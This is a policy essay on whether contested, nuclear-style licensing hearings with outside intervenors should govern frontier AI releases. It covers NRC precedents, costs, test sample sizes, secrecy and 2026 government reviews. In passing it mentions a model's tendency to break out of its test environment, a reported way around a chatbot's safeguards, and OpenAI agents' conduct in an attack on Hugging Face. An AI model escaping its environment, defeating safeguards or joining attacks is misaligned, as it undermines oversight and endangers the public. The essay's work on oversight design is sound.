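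Out of every 15 proceedings with a hearing request, the NRC expects boards to admit an intervenor in nine but to hear evidence in only five. The second figure is rough and depends partly on the mix of applications the agency expects. Counts of the individual contentions that boards have upheld since 2004 are harder to find, and the NRC's estimate doesn't include one.

The other four end earlier, sometimes because the applicant has fixed the problem and made the contention moot. In those cases the intervenor has changed the application, but a tally of rulings would show no win.

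Plenty of challenges simply fail. In June 2025 a board rejected the latest contentions from five citizens' groups against restarting the Palisades plant in Michigan, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Three-judge NRC panel denies latest Palisades challenge* (2025). Outright wins are rarer, and the best-known ones had mixed results:

| Case | What the board did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Byron reactors, Illinois, 1984 | Refused an operating licence because it lacked confidence in the builder's quality checks | After an appeal and more hearings, the board authorised the licence nine months later |
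| Spent-fuel store, Utah, 2003 | Found the risk of a military jet crashing into the site too high | After further analysis, a divided board ruled for the company in 2005 |
| Calvert Cliffs 3, Maryland, 2012 | Held that a French-owned applicant could not get a licence | The company later withdrew its application |
| Dewey-Burdock uranium mine, South Dakota, 2015 | Found the review of Native American cultural sites inadequate, and added a licence condition on old drill holes | The licence stayed in force while the staff did more work |

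Byron and the Utah store are the most relevant to AI, because in both cases the NRC staff had largely sided with the applicant and the board disagreed after hearing the opponents. At Calvert Cliffs the staff already agreed with the intervenors, so the hearing probably changed little. The Dewey-Burdock condition is a small but concrete safety gain. These are four selected cases from three decades, so they can't show how often a hearing improves on expert review.

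A hearing can also miss the risk that later causes an accident. When opponents contested the operating licence for Three Mile Island's second reactor, one long-running issue was the risk of an aircraft crash. The 1979 accident began with equipment failures, and the operators made it worse because they misread what was happening. Intervenors in an AI hearing could likewise spend 45 days on biological weapons and overlook a model's tendency to break out of its test environment.

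But expert reviewers can be right and still be ignored. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the Atomic Energy Commission approved the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1956. The agency's own advisory committee had found too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely, and the commission's chairman had already agreed to attend the groundbreaking. Labour unions forced a hearing and took the case to the Supreme Court, where they lost in 1961. In 1966, part of the reactor's fuel melted, without releasing radiation.

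The unions didn't stop Fermi 1, but they made the commission publicly defend a decision it had made against expert advice. In 1957 Congress required the advisory committee's reports on reactor applications to be public. An AI law could require the same for government test reports, with the dangerous details removed. That would provide some of the benefit of a hearing with almost no delay.

### What judges, officials and the industry have said

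In 1974 an appeal board of the Atomic Energy Commission defended the hearings, writing that intervenors had been the first to raise many of the substantial safety and environmental issues that boards later examined. Licensing judges have an interest in believing their work is useful, but they also see more of the evidence than almost anyone else.

Orrick gives no figures for the industry's complaint that hearings often have little to do with safety, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has partly agreed with it. An NRC memo on the criticism that followed Three Mile Island explains that abuses led the agency to narrow its test for admitting contentions. In 2026 the NRC complained that in many proceedings non-lawyers had misunderstood the procedure and made arguments that boards had no power to consider. That is good evidence of wasted time, but a resident who misunderstands the procedure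 can still be right about a safety issue, such as a flood wall.

People who call hearings useless sometimes rely on evidence from mandatory hearings in which nobody opposed the application. The Breakthrough Institute's *Rethinking Uncontested Mandatory Hearings at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* reports that Dan Dorman, formerly the agency's most senior staff member, told a congressional hearing that he didn't believe a formal hearing on an uncontested application was necessary for safety. The Idaho National Laboratory analysis that Finan cites likewise found that mandatory hearings offered little benefit. This is evidence that AI regulators shouldn't hold a formal hearing when nobody disputes the release, but they can learn very little from it about contested hearings.

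### Why wins are a poor measure

An applicant that expects a challenge has a reason to fix problems before it files. B. Paul Cotter, then the chief licensing board judge, told an NRC commissioner in 1981 that staff and applicants prepared their reports more carefully if they knew the reports would be examined in public. He added that preparing for a hearing often made the parties rethink the issues.

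Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 out of 100 applications would contain a serious flaw if nobody could contest them. Applicants fix 15 of these flaws because they expect a hearing, and the hearings catch two more. The right to a hearing has then prevented 17 flaws, but a critic who counts rulings would find only two successes. The critic's count would be correct if applicants would have fixed the 15 anyway to satisfy the NRC staff, but the rulings would be the same in both cases.

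Comparing nuclear applications that face hearings with those that don't gives little evidence of what hearings add, because opponents usually contest large reactors, which are far more complicated than the amendments they leave alone. An AI regulator could get better evidence by randomly choosing which of the less dangerous releases outsiders may contest, telling developers early, and comparing the safety cases they file for each group. With 10 to 30 hearings a year across the industry, a clear answer would take several years.

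Hearings could also make developers less candid. Engineers often tell friendly testers about weaknesses they would never put in a document that an opponent might read. If the developer's lawyers start editing test reports in anticipation of a hearing, closed expert review could get worse. Duties to record and report test results would limit this, but they wouldn't restore the informal conversations.

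A hearing is worth holding if *bL* is greater than *cT*, where *b* is how much it lowers the chance of a catastrophe beyond what closed expert review achieves, *L* is the loss from the catastrophe, *c* is the daily cost of waiting, and *T* is the number of days the hearing adds. If waiting cost $20 million a day, a figure chosen for illustration, adding 45 days would cost $900 million. To justify that cost, the hearing would have to lower the chance of a $1 trillion pandemic by about one in 1,100. If closed testing would have taken 30 of those days anyway, the hearing adds only 15, and a reduction of about one in 3,300 is enough.

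The labour hardly affects this sum. Under the older rules, the NRC expected everyone involved in contested proceedings to spend a combined $56.7 million a year, or about $3.8 million per proceeding.

### Closed review at the White House

The US government already reviews frontier models in private. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a process it called voluntary and stated that nothing in it authorised mandatory licensing. The administration reportedly finalised a framework for the process in early August but did not publish it.

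On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the controls barred foreign nationals from using the models even inside the United States. Anthropic found this too complicated to enforce and shut the models down for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards, after private talks between the company and the White House.

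OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while the Anthropic models were still offline. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners and shared the list with officials. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing, whatever the order calls them, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

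The government had a serious reason to act. The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that Mythos had new and dangerous hacking abilities, and the June controls followed another company's report of a way around Fable's safeguards. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. There is also a good case for keeping such a report secret for a while, because publishing the method would help attackers.

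But secrecy about a method doesn't require secrecy about the standard. Cato complains that no outsider knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. It also says that the government relied on verbal evidence, with no report of an expert-led evaluation. The Center for American Progress worries more about favouritism. It points out that under unpublished rules, a president could give one political party early access to a new model and refuse the other.

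Published reasons and a right of appeal for the developer would fix much of this without admitting any outsider. Both think tanks want roughly this, although Cato would also let scientists criticise a decision. The remedy wouldn't help an outsider who thought officials had been too lenient.

The Fable episode is stronger evidence for outside testing than for hearings. Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials and received assurances that it was safe. Those testers either missed the way around the safeguards or thought it unimportant. The company that reported it didn't need a hearing, because officials acted on the report. A university researcher with the same result might have waited much longer for a reply, and would have had no way to insist on one.

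A hearing would have added the most after the suspension began. The tribunal could have asked an independent team to reproduce the method, let Anthropic answer in writing, and published a ruling that left out the method. The 19 days the models were offline would probably have been enough time, judging by how fast outside testers worked later that summer.

### How fast outside testers work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, carried out 122 test runs from 25 to 28 July 2026. It reported the results about a week later, so testing and writing took about 11 days. That would fit within the 18 days of testing and three days of writing in the illustrative 45-day schedule.

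However, the institute is a poor proxy for a citizens' group because it has permanent staff, established relations with developers and its own testing software. The 11 days also exclude the time it needed to design the tests and arrange access. An intervenor starting from nothing could spend most of her 18 days on that work.

At the institute's pace, an intervenor could complete about 549 runs in 18 days. A test of this size can find common problems much more reliably than rare ones. If a model misbehaves with probability *r* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing the misbehavior at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

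| Rate of misbehaviour | Chance of seeing it in 122 runs | Chance in 549 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | Over 99 per cent | Over 99 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 71 per cent | Over 99 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 11 per cent | 42 per cent |

If 122 runs turned up no misbehaviour, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 2.4 per cent. At that rate, a model with millions of users would misbehave constantly. Short tests therefore suit an intervenor better than a developer. She can refute a claim that safeguards are reliable with a few clear failures, while the developer needs a very large number of clean runs to support it. Outsiders could do useful work in weeks if they chose contentions that a few failures could prove. They would struggle with a claim that takes human volunteers to test, or one about behaviour that appears once in a million conversations.

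METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, took longer on a harder task, investigating how OpenAI's agents had behaved in the July attack on Hugging Face. It published its report in late August, about six weeks after the attack. METR called the work brief and may have started well after the attack, so the investigation could have taken much less than six weeks. If it did take that long, it would use up nearly all of a 45-day challenge. An investigation like this also depends on the developer's internal records, which most outsiders would need a tribunal's order to see.

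### Access and computing power

An intervenor with an ordinary customer account can test a model's safeguards but not its underlying abilities. To learn whether a chatbot could help somebody make a pathogen if the safeguards failed, she needs a version without them, which is the version the developer most wants to keep from outsiders. The tribunal could let her use it only at a secure site, and only if her contention concerned those abilities.

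She would also need the developer's test results at the start, or she might spend much of her time repeating the tests. The Breakthrough Institute's *NRC Should Streamline Adjudications, not Shift the Burden* supports faster nuclear hearings but opposed the NRC's abandoned plan to have the parties argue the merits before admission.

Computing power is mostly a practical problem. At a hypothetical $100 per run, 549 runs would cost about $55,000, and a developer could easily supply that much computing in kind. But if the intervenor worked on the developer's machines, the developer's engineers could see her prompts and train the model to refuse them before she filed her evidence. A government laboratory or an independent cloud company could instead host the locked copy and seal the records until the ruling.

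### Paying for a challenge

The NRC values a petitioner's time at about $296 an hour, so the 1,950 hours it estimates for a case under the older rules would cost about $577,000. Specialists in AI or biosecurity would probably cost more. At the nuclear rate, 10 to 30 hearings a year would cost about $6 million to $17 million. That is less than the invented $20 million cost of delaying one release by one day, so a small levy on developers could pay for every intervenor.

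American nuclear intervenors don't get this help. *Agency Funding of Indigent Public Interest Intervenors in Administrative Proceedings* recounts that the NRC tentatively concluded in the 1970s that it could fund intervenors when it found this necessary, but two court decisions then complicated the question. The agency decided against general funding in 1976, and Congress has since barred it from using its appropriations to compensate intervenors. An AI regulator would need explicit statutory authority to fund them.

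Some other regulators do help outsiders pay to take part. Canada's nuclear regulator gives them grants, and California's utility regulator reimburses groups that make a substantial contribution to its decisions. Reimbursement discourages weak cases, but a small group may be unable to raise half a million dollars up front without knowing whether it will get the money back. An AI tribunal could pay part of the cost when it admits a contention and the rest if the intervenor's evidence proves useful, even when the intervenor loses.

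### Trade secrets and dangerous information

Arguing over sensitive documents takes time, even when they aren't classified. In a recent case over the permit for a reactor project at a Dow chemical site in Texas, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced on 10 June 2025 that hearings could be requested, and the petitioner filed four contentions on 11 August, according to an order from a commission licensing board. The petitioner then supplemented its petition with sensitive non-public information, and filed a second corrected version in December. On 22 January 2026 the board told the parties that its ruling on the supplement would stay secret until they had proposed redactions.

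By then 226 days had passed since the notice, enough for four OpenAI releases at the recent average. Not all of that delay came from secrecy, but even a small part of it would be too long for an AI tribunal. The tribunal could write its ruling in two parts from the start, a public one with the reasons and a restricted one with the technical details, so that the public could learn who had won without waiting for agreement on redactions.

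Trade secrets and dangerous information also need different treatment. A competitor shouldn't see how a developer trained its model, but a university scientist under a protective order often can. A working method for making a pathogen is dangerous no matter who reads it, so the tribunal should let very few people read it.

### Cleared advocates and a public opposing team

One remedy is a pool of advocates and technical experts who already hold security clearances. Britain uses special advocates in some immigration and national security cases, where they see the secret evidence and argue for a person who can't see it. Once they have seen it, they generally need permission to discuss the case with that person, so they may not hear an innocent explanation for something in the file.

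That weakness would probably do less harm in an AI case. The useful knowledge would mostly be scientific, and a cleared biologist could judge the developer's evidence without asking the intervenor. But a lawyer alone would be of little use, and few specialists understand frontier models, hold clearances and have no financial tie to a developer. The regulator would have to recruit the pool well before the first hearing, because background checks can take months.

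A publicly funded opposing team would go further. Many American states have an office that argues for consumers when a utility asks to raise its prices. A similar office for AI would have its own lawyers, testers and budget, and a duty to make the best honest case against each release that reached a hearing. If each case took the NRC's 1,950 hours, 10 to 30 hearings a year would need about 11 to 33 full-time staff. The staff could have access from the first day and would learn from one model what to look for in the next.

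Using a team of officials is the most convincing way to prepare a challenge in weeks, but it is also the closest to closed expert review. A government that wanted quick approvals could cut the team's budget or appoint a leader who seldom objected. Its members would also see the same developers every few months, and some would hope to work for them. Unlike ordinary government testers, the team would have to argue against the release before a tribunal that gave public reasons.

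Outsiders should therefore be able to give the team their evidence, and to bring a contention themselves if the team declines to. A researcher who had found a way around a chatbot's safeguards could hand over her method for cleared staff to try on the unreleased version. If they refused, she would have to show the tribunal that her method worked on the developer's previous model before getting access to the new one. This would be harder if the danger came from an ability the previous model didn't have.
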